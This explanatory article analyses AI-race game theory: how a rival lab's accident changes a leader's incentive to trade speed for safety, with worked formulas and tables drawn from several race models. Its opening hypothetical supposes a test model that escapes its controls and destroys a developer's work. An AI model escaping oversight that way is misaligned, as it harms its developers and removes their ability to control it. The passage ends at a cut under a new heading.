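# How a rival's accident changes the incentive to slow down in an AI race

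## Background: races, accidents and the two effects

An AI race is a competition to develop advanced AI in which being ahead is an advantage. Suppose developer A, the leader, is six months ahead of developer B, the follower. The distance between them is the margin. Then B has an accident in which a model it is testing escapes its controls and destroys part of B's work. B needs four months to repair the damage, and this delay is its setback. The accident hurts nobody else and the race goes on, but A is now ten months ahead and has to decide whether to slow down, carry on or speed up. Rivals of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a similar decision in 2026 after an accident there.

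B's accident can change A's behaviour in two ways. A has seen a system much like its own do damage, so it may now think the technology is more dangerous. The risk effect is any change in A's behaviour that results from this new estimate. B has also fallen further behind, and the margin effect is any change in A's behaviour that results from that.

The risk effect usually favours caution. Keller and Rady (2015) give an example from aviation in *Breakdowns*. Aircraft manufacturers wanted to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After a series of incidents on Boeing's 787 Dreamliners, in which lithium-ion batteries were the suspected cause of fires, its rival Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its own A350.

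The margin effect, by contrast, has no usual direction. A could use its four extra months for testing and still finish six months before B, or it could decide that the race is nearly won and hurry to finish. B's reaction also matters, because after falling further behind it may give up or start taking risks.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) supports this with a formal model of two states competing to field a dangerous military technology. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if one is far ahead, but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. By that logic, B's accident reduces competition by widening A's lead. The same accident at A would shrink the lead from six months to two and make the race more dangerous.

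*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the effect of catching up depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is close behind will cut corners on safety for a chance at the lead, so the shared risk falls if it draws level. If two such rivals were tied, a setback that left one slightly behind would therefore raise the danger.

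*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds both tendencies within a single race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. A leader can put safety first if it can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time. But a follower that sees the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system early to avoid losing everything.

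### The ideas behind race models

All three works use race models. These are mathematical games in which competitors choose how fast or how safely to develop a technology, and each benefits from being ahead.

The basic trade-off in an AI race is between speed and safety. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and a country that adopts safety measures may slow its own AI development while others continue theirs. *To regulate or not* (2019) reduces the trade-off to a choice between SAFE development, which carries an extra cost and moves at speed 1, and UNSAFE development, which avoids that cost and moves faster.

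In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms develop at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum. Safety work advances at a fixed rate between the two. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at the same speed as safety work.

Hazard is the probability of disaster per unit of time. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is a little below 12 percent because disaster can strike only if it hasn't already. In models that don't include time, hazard is the probability of disaster per unit of safety given up.

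Hazard also explains why a developer can go faster than is good for the group. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but considers only the added danger to its own stake, which is a third of the total when there are three equal labs.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose A and B each test for eight weeks. If either would gain by testing for seven while the other stayed at eight, then eight weeks each is not an equilibrium. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that respond to one another by repeatedly cutting safety a little, until no team gains from a further cut. The resulting equilibrium is not necessarily good for the competitors. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs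 take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The pace that is best for the three labs as a group would take 69 months.

Some races have more than one equilibrium, and the outcome then depends heavily on what each firm expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that when risk is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. They quote remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that fit this description. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed and added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach.

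As described above, the margin grew from six months to ten after B's accident. Models usually express it in units of capability rather than months. It is denoted Δ when competitors choose once and G when they choose continuously over time.

Enmity measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (the rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If team A values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, then with an enmity of 0.3 it values its rival B's success at 0.7. Higher enmity gives A more reason to accept danger to win.

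Researchers apply these models to both companies and states. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms but think their results might also fit competition between the United States and China. Companies and governments may value the same margin very differently, because a company's executives and board weigh profits while a government weighs national security.

### Three questions about any accident

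An accident widens the lead if it happens to the follower, and narrows or reverses it if it happens to the leader. If A is six months ahead of B, a four-month setback at B extends A's lead to ten months. The same setback at A cuts the lead to two months, and an eight-month setback at A puts B ahead by two. In that last case, B has just seen its rival's system fail and also has a new lead, which it can use to slow down or try to keep.

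The effect of an accident depends on whether the developer that has it stays in the race. Four months of repairs only shift the distances, but a developer may also run out of money, or its government may shut it down. In a race of two, the survivor then has no rival left. With more competitors, the leader's margin can grow or shrink when a developer drops out. Suppose a third developer, C, is nine months behind A. If B drops out, A's lead over its nearest rival grows from six months to nine. If A drops out, B takes first place but is only three months ahead of C, so the race is closer at the front than it was before the accident.

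The number of labs matters separately from the distances. Gan finds that more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the total hazard at a given common pace does not depend on the number of labs. In that case, an exit should ease the pressure on the remaining labs. If each lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, an extra lab can lead the others to slow down, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

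How much B's accident reveals about a danger that all competitors share depends on its cause. A learns little about its own systems if B's model escaped because an engineer at B misconfigured a server, but a lot if the cause was a training method that both companies use. Keller and Rady assume that the machines in their model are either all good or all bad, so each breakdown makes every user more pessimistic. AI developers can't assume that and have to work out from incomplete information whether an accident came from the technology or from the company that had it. They have a motive to blame the company, since that conclusion lets them carry on. Blaming B can even lead A to speed up, because if A comes to think B is careless, it has a new reason to keep B from winning.

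### The missing accident

The race continues after B's accident, whereas the disaster in most race models happens once and ends the game for everybody.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, and in *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster affects all states equally. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's project either succeeds or causes an AI disaster, and the game ends either way. No developer in these models sees a rival's accident and then chooses its next move.

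This is a reasonable simplification for papers about extinction or the loss of control over AI, but it leaves the more ordinary case without a model of its own. The exceptions cover only parts of that case. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on players who ignore safety, so one competitor's recklessness need not ruin the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) includes a private setback that the rival survives, but it can happen only after the last round, and only to a participant who has won or tied, so nobody races on afterwards. Keller and Rady model repeated, survivable failures that everyone observes and learns from, but their players gain nothing from being ahead, so there is no margin effect.

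We can work around this gap by treating an accident as a change in a model's inputs. A setback at the follower means a larger margin, bad news about the technology means a higher hazard, and an exit means fewer competitors. We then solve the model before and after the change and compare the two equilibria. A limitation of this method is that it treats every accident as a complete surprise, whereas developers who expected accidents, including their own, would already have allowed for them in the first equilibrium. Also, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, both may remain after the inputs change, in which case the comparison doesn't show which one the competitors end up in.

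Tan is one of the few authors to apply this reasoning to a survivable accident, which Tan calls a "warning shot". The players are two states, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each state deploys AGI once its value passes a threshold, the point at which leading starts to pay better than following. Write I for the cost of the investment, D for the cost of a global disaster, p for the probability that A's AGI would be safe, and q for A's estimate of the same probability for B's. A's threshold is then

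V = [I − D(p − q)] / p

A lower threshold means earlier deployment. If A thinks the two sides are equally safe, p − q is zero and D drops out. Both states suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so its size then doesn't affect whether A would rather lead or follow. Setting I = 1 and using illustrative values for the other variables shows how much depends on what A concludes from B's accident.

| What A concludes | p | q | D | A's threshold |
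|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.25 |
| A disaster would be twice as costly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Both sides' AGI is less safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Only B's AGI is less safe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both are less safe, B's more so | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 |

Tan argues that a warning shot will not by itself slow the race, and may accelerate it if each side thinks its own safety work is better. This is right for an accident that changes only D, and the last two rows show the acceleration. But the same equation gives a higher threshold, and so a slower race, when the accident lowers A's confidence in both sides equally. In the last row, A has become more worried about its own system but still deploys earlier than it would have before the accident, because it has also become more worried about B's system, which would win if A waited.

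## One-shot theory: Racing to the precipice with an accident added

An accident is easiest to add to a model in which each team makes only one choice. "Racing to the precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues (technical report 2013; *AI & Society* 2016), presents such a model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

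The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity, and 0 after a disaster. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, while team B has 0.6 and 0.4. A wins because its capability minus its safety level is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for B, and its AI has a 60 percent chance of success. If enmity is 0.5, A's expected payoff is 0.6 and B's is 0.3.

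The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 point to its score. If µ is 0.2, that 1 point is five times the largest possible difference in capability, so a weak but reckless team can easily win. If µ is 10, recklessness rarely changes the result.

### How the margin determines the winner's safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and A leads B by a margin Δ. A wants to be as safe as it can, because it gains nothing from an AI that fails, but the danger that B will overtake it limits how safe it can be.

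To overtake A, B has to choose a safety level more than Δ below A's. If A's safety is s, B's chance of success after overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ. If B stays behind, A succeeds with probability s and B's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. B stays behind when

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

A therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, A's safety level is 0.6. At that level, B can expect 0.3 from staying behind and slightly less from overtaking. If A chose 0.7 instead, B could expect just under 0.4 from overtaking, which is more than the 0.35 it could expect from staying behind.

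B's safety in this equilibrium is (1 − e)Δ/e, as Emery-Xu and colleagues show in their more general version of the model. In the example, this is 0.3, which makes B's score equal to A's. A wins ties but would lose if it added any more safety.

Lower safety levels can also be equilibria. If B chose 0.2, A would stay at 0.5, because any increase would let B win. But winning that way would give B only 0.2, less than the 0.25 it could have had by letting A win. Emery-Xu and colleagues give another reason to set these equilibria aside. When they add luck to the race, only one equilibrium remains, and A's safety in it approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

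### Three information cases

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In the no-information case, teams don't even know their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

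With private information, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Its safety is then c/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so more capable teams take more precautions. The total danger is the average of 1 − s over all the capabilities the winner might have. Working out that integral gives a disaster probability of

1 − nµ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

when µ is less than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

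In the public-information case solved above, the total is an average over all possible margins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it as 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is less than e. For larger µ, the formula needs the additional term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)µⁿ].

The table gives the resulting probabilities of disaster for µ = 1.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 |
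|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 43.8% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 29.6% | 39.8% | 51.9% | 63.0% |

Having no information is safest in every column. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity. With private information, a team takes big risks only if its own capability is low, and such a team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, even a highly capable leader takes big risks if the second team is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

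### Adding an accident

The following extension of the model is not by Armstrong and colleagues, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimated. It starts from the case where each team knows the other's capability.

In the original model, a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that the probability of disaster is h(1 − s), where h is the hazard the teams perceive. If h is 0.8, a winner with no precautions has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, and if h is 1, the model is the same as the original. An accident can raise h, which produces the risk effect, and the setback it causes can change Δ, which produces the margin effect.

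If A wins with safety s, its AI succeeds with probability 1 − h(1 − s). To overtake, B has to accept a safety level lower than A's by Δ, which reduces the chance of success by hΔ. B stays behind when this loss is at least as large as the benefit of winning, which is e times A's chance of success:

1 − h(1 − s) ≤ hΔ/e

Solving for s gives the highest safety level that A can afford:

s = Δ/e − (1/h − 1)

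This level is at most 1. It is at least Δ because A can stay ahead with a safety level of Δ even when B's safety is 0, the lowest it can go.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the perceived hazard is 0.8. Then B has an accident.

| Situation | h | Δ | A's safety | Perceived chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 52% |
| Accident raises only the hazard | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 40% |
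| Accident widens only the margin | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Accident does both | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 20% |

The risk effect adds 0.25 to A's safety and the margin effect adds 0.20. Together they add 0.45, because h and Δ appear in separate terms of the formula. The effects sum exactly only while A's safety stays between its lower and upper limits.

The chance of disaster falls when the hazard rises because a higher hazard makes overtaking less attractive to B. A can then choose more safety, which more than offsets the extra danger. However, these chances of disaster are based on the teams' own estimates of the hazard. If the hazard was 1 all along and the accident only revealed it, the true chance of disaster beforehand was 65 percent, not 52. If the hazard is really 0.8 and the accident made both teams too pessimistic, their pessimism lowers the true chance to 32 percent when the margin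 is unchanged. How much one accident should change the teams' estimate of h is a question for theories of learning.

A mild scare may not change behaviour. With the same margin and enmity, A's safety stays at its lower limit of 0.3 for any hazard below about 0.77. An accident that raised h from 0.5 to 0.75 would therefore leave behaviour unchanged, even though the perceived chance of disaster would rise from 35 to about 53 percent. B would already like to overtake A at these levels of hazard, but it can't because it has no precautions left to drop.

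### Whose fear matters

The formula uses B's estimate of the hazard. A's estimate doesn't matter, because A wants as much safety as it can have without losing, however large it thinks the hazard is. If B's accident alarms A but B dismisses it as bad luck, A's safety stays at 0.35. If the accident alarms B and A knows this, A's safety rises to 0.60, even if A's own estimate hasn't changed.

In this model, the caution learned from a rival's accident has its full effect on the race only when the leader has the accident and the follower is watching. When the follower has the accident, the leader's alarm can't slow the race, so any risk effect has to come from the lesson the follower draws from its own accident.

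But an accident at the leading team also narrows its margin. Suppose A has the accident, both teams raise their estimate of the hazard from 0.8 to 1, and A loses an amount k of capability. A's safety is then (0.3 − k)/0.5. A setback of 0.05 leaves it at 0.50, still higher than the 0.35 before the accident. A setback of 0.125 returns it to 0.35, and beyond that point the lost margin lowers safety by more than the higher hazard estimate raises it. A setback of 0.2 brings safety down to 0.20, and one of 0.3 leaves the teams equal in capability, with no safety at all.

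A larger setback puts B in front, and its lead lets it choose some safety. If A loses 0.4, B leads by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.20. Once A's setback exceeds 0.475, the winner's safety is again above its original level. For setbacks between 0.125 and 0.475, the accident makes both teams more afraid and the race more dangerous.

The trade-off depends on enmity, e. While safety stays between its limits, a rise in perceived hazard from h₀ to h₁ offsets a loss of margin of e(1/h₀ − 1/h₁). In the example, that loss is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125.

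### When fear changes nothing

The table repeats the example of B's accident for higher levels of enmity.

| Enmity | Before the accident | Hazard rises to 1 | Margin widens to 0.4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At an enmity of 1, a greater hazard has no effect on A's safety. B gets nothing if A succeeds, so it prefers even a small chance of success to staying behind, and it drops all its precautions. A can then take only the precautions that its margin over B allows. Bad news about the technology raises the perceived chance of disaster from 56 to 70 percent, but neither team changes its behavior.

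That result applies to news that a disaster is more likely. An accident can also convince people that a disaster would be worse than they thought. In this model, enmity measures how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster, so it falls if a disaster comes to seem worse and the rival's win does not.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of the disaster separately. Its players are two states, and each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe at −C, where C can be greater than 1. On the older model's scale, this is an enmity of W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good (C = 1), enmity is only 0.5. If an accident then raised C to 3, enmity would fall to 0.25, and A's safety in our example would rise from 0.35 to 0.95.

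This appears to contradict Tan, who finds that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on a race between equally safe rivals. The difference comes from the margin. In Tan's basic case, safety is the same whoever deploys first, so taking the lead adds no danger. In the extended model, B can take the lead only by being less safe than A, and it cares how bad a disaster would be. When the margin is zero, the two models agree, because the winner's safety is 0 however likely or severe a disaster is.

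Roussel and colleagues also model competitors that can't fine-tune their safety. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and their perceived harm from a catastrophe is low enough, both race. When one has a clear enough lead, it may pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A follower's accident could lead to this outcome by widening the gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader avoids that outcome by adding only as much safety as it can without tempting the follower to try to overtake, but a government that can only stop or continue doesn't have that option.

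An accident could also reduce enmity by persuading rivals to share the prize. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every firm valued these donations as highly as its own success, a promise to donate half the prize would halve the enmity that affects their decisions. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous, which suggests that the period after a frightening accident would be a good time to propose one. Tan thinks that a warning shot can slow a race if it is severe enough to bring about windfall clauses or liability for unsafe deployment.

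### Why the leader never presses ahead

In every example so far, A uses its wider margin to increase safety, because it has no other use for the margin. The prize is worth 1 however much A wins by, and A can't finish earlier because the model doesn't include time. Once A's lead is large enough for complete safety, a larger lead doesn't benefit A.

The model therefore can't represent a company that responds to its rival's accident by trying to increase its lead. That would require some reward for being further ahead, such as profits during the race or a chance to finish before the rival recovers. Models with time can include such rewards. The one-shot result that a wider lead makes the leader safer comes partly from leaving them out.

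The follower also has only two options, to overtake or stay behind, and in equilibrium it stays behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, the very hostile follower can use a risky technology while still behind, so a wider margin can be dangerous.

### What an accident reveals

An accident can also show rivals how capable B's system was, for example if the system breaks out of strong controls. This moves the race from what Armstrong and colleagues call private information towards public information.

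Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5, and let the hazard be 1, as in the original model. A has a capability of 0.9 and knows nothing about B's, so it chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. Suppose an accident at B then makes both capabilities public. If B's capability is 0.5, the margin is 0.4 and A's safety rises to 0.8. If it is 0.8, the margin is only 0.1 and A's safety falls to 0.2. If it is 0.6, A's safety does not change.

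An accident that sets a rival back can still make the leader less careful if it also shows that the rival was closer than the leader had assumed. Suppose that B was at 0.8 and the accident sets it back by 0.1. A's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.2, but A had assumed a larger lead, so when it learns the true figure it cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, changed the conclusion about information by adding luck. In their model the team with the higher score is only more likely to win. If A's score is higher by g, its chance of winning against a single rival is

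1 / [1 + exp(−mg)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the race approaches the original model. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5, and 88 percent when m is 20.

They find that ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private information, but public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough. In their simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. The original formulas give both cases the same 49.5 percent chance of disaster at these settings, so the difference between them comes entirely from adding luck. Luck matters most to teams that know they are close. Cutting corners gains them little if the result is largely random, so they quickly become more careful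 as decisiveness falls.

An accident that reveals a close rival should therefore do the most harm late in a race, when developers know what they have to do to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the change in decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was putting speed first.

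Their evidence that public information calms a race is weaker. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. According to the theory, discovering such a wide lead should have slowed the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so nearly all of the build-up came after the discovery.

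Luck also weakens the effect of a wider margin. Without luck, widening the margin from 0.3 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and a hazard of 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 40 to 20 percent. Solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues for a decisiveness of 10 gives a smaller fall, from 41 to 29 percent, because B now wins some of the time and is less careful than A even after the margin widens.

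An accident at B may also teach both teams that a losing project can do harm, which can give each team less reason to take precautions. In the basic model, only the winner's AI is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. If the two count equally, each team takes fewer precautions because it gets less of the benefit from its own. At an enmity of 0.9, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety matters, provided that neither level reaches the maximum of 1.

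### When the accident removes a competitor

An accident may force the team that has it out of the race. Suppose teams A, B and C have known capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, with an enmity of 0.5 and a hazard of 1. A's safety level is 0.6. It rises to 0.8 if B drops out, because A's nearest rival is then C, and stays at 0.6 if C drops out. If A drops out, B wins with a safety level of only 0.2, because C is close behind.

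An outsider who doesn't know the teams' capabilities should usually expect less danger with fewer teams. In the earlier table, going from three teams to two never increases the chance of disaster. But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams have private information and skill matters a lot. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, losing the third team raises the chance of disaster from 3.1 to 4.7 percent, because a weak and reckless team is more likely to win when it has fewer rivals to beat.

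Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. An accident that leads to a merger should therefore make the race safer, because the firm's chips and researchers pass to a surviving firm and the total stays the same. The effect is less clear if those resources disappear with the firm, because the total then shrinks along with the number of firms.

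Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. An accident that convinced every firm that AGI was a bad bet might therefore not persuade any of them to leave. The critical number also affects what the surviving firms do with extra resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can make it safer when there are few firms.

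Gan assumes instead that each lab has its own computing power, which doesn't change when another lab leaves. In the illustrative calibration, three labs each use 50 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. With two labs, the figures fall to 11 percent and 53 percent. But going from five labs to four changes neither figure. In both cases, the labs use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research, the maximum the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

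## Dynamic theory: when a wider lead tempts the leader to keep racing

In the one-shot model, the leader uses a wider lead to improve safety because the extra lead has no other value to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms earn profits throughout the race, and a firm earns more the further ahead it is, so a leader can gain by continuing to race.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow AI development without a government making them. Their question comes from an essay published the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to develop more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

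### Speed, safety and profit

The two firms can change speed at any moment. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so a firm that races at speed 1 for 0.4 units of time gains 0.4 units of capability. The safety threshold is the highest capability that existing safety work can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g. A firm that paces develops at speed g, which is half its top speed if g is 0.5.

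The hazard depends only on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold and positive once the firm is above it, and it never falls as the firm moves further above. A follower therefore adds no danger of its own, however fast it advances. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up with it.

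Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 of capability earns 22 percent more, and its rival earns about 10 percent less. If both gain 0.1, both earn about 10 percent more. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

### Three levels of hazard

The main result, Theorem 1, depends on a single number for the danger, the effective hazard λ. If the hazard jumps to a constant value when a firm crosses the threshold, λ is that value. If the hazard rises with distance past the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. It is a weighted average of the hazards a racing firm meets, with the most weight on the early ones.

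Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a follower races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to slow down and let it catch up. Once the firms are level on the threshold, they pace together from then on. The middle column of the table uses the values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 from one of their examples.

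| Effective hazard λ | In the example | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Growth rates explain both cutoffs. When two firms race, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β, but the hazard reduces expected growth to α − β − λ, which is 1 − λ in the example. When two level firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), or 0.5, with no hazard. Pacing together is therefore better than racing together if λ is above 0.5. If λ is below 0.5, the firms cannot pace together indefinitely, because either could earn more by racing, whatever its rival did. If they also discount the future heavily enough, the only outcome from a level start on the threshold is that both race forever, even when each firm can base its choices on everything that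 has happened so far.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader's profit then grows at αg − β, which is 0 in the example. If λ is above 1, racing makes expected profit shrink, so the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

### A setback for the follower

Capability never falls in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a firm's choice in these equilibria depends only on the two current capabilities and the threshold, so an accident amounts to restarting the game from a new position. The calculation below restarts the game in this way. It uses their formulas but is not in their paper, and it assumes that the hazard is constant above the threshold.

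Suppose A is on the threshold and leads B by a margin G. If A races for good, B races too and the margin never closes. For each unit of profit that A earns now, this future is worth

R = 1/(r − α + β + λ)

If A paces instead, B gains on it at a speed of 1 − g and draws level after a time of G/(1 − g). Both then pace, which is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)) for each unit of profit at that point. While A waits, the present value of its profit falls at the rate a = r + β − αg. Slowing down is therefore worth

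1/a + (P − 1/a) × exp[−aG/(1 − g)]

This is more than R only if the margin is below

G* = ((1 − g)/a) × ln[(P − 1/a)/(R − 1/a)]

With the example's values and a hazard of 0.9, R is 0.345, P is 0.4 and 1/a is 0.333, so G* is about 0.29. The table shows what A does before and after an accident at B that reduces B's capability by 0.3.

| Situation | λ | Margin | G* | Value of racing for good | Value of slowing | A's choice |
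|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.345 | 0.370 | Slow |
| Accident widens only the margin | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.345 | 0.339 | Race |
| Accident raises only the hazard | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.337 | 0.370 | Slow |
| Accident does both | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.337 | 0.339 | Slow |

A was willing to slow down when it was 0.1 ahead. The rival's setback alone makes A race permanently, but if the accident also raises A's estimate of the hazard to 0.97, A slows down.

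The difference in value to A between racing and slowing is small. At a margin of 0.4 and a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth only 1.6 percent more. For that gain, A accepts a disaster that is certain to come eventually, after 1.1 units of time on average.

How much the hazard has to rise depends on where it started, because G* increases slowly at first and then without limit.

| Hazard λ | Largest margin at which A slows |
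|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A leader with a margin of 0.4 slows only if the hazard is above about 0.947. If A's estimate of the hazard was 0.9, a rise of about 5 percent is enough to offset the setback. If it was just over 0.70, barely enough to make A slow at a margin of 0.1, it has to rise by about 35 percent.

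These numbers illustrate the direction of the effects, not their size. If a unit of time is three years, margins of 0.1 and 0.4 are leads of about 4 and 14 months at full speed, and a hazard of 0.9 is a 26 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. But r = 3 then means that a firm values a dollar of profit due in a year at 37 cents. With a more ordinary discount rate of 10 percent a year, the unit is 30 years, and the same margins are leads of 3 and 12 years.

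An accident at the leader has the opposite effect. Suppose A is on the threshold, 0.4 ahead of B, when an accident sets it back by 0.3, while the hazard stays at 0.9. Both firms race at first, since development below the threshold is safe. When A reaches the threshold again, it is only 0.1 ahead, so it slows down, whereas before the accident it would have kept racing. In the one-shot model, the same reduction in A's lead would have made the race more dangerous.

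### Why a larger lead is harder to give up

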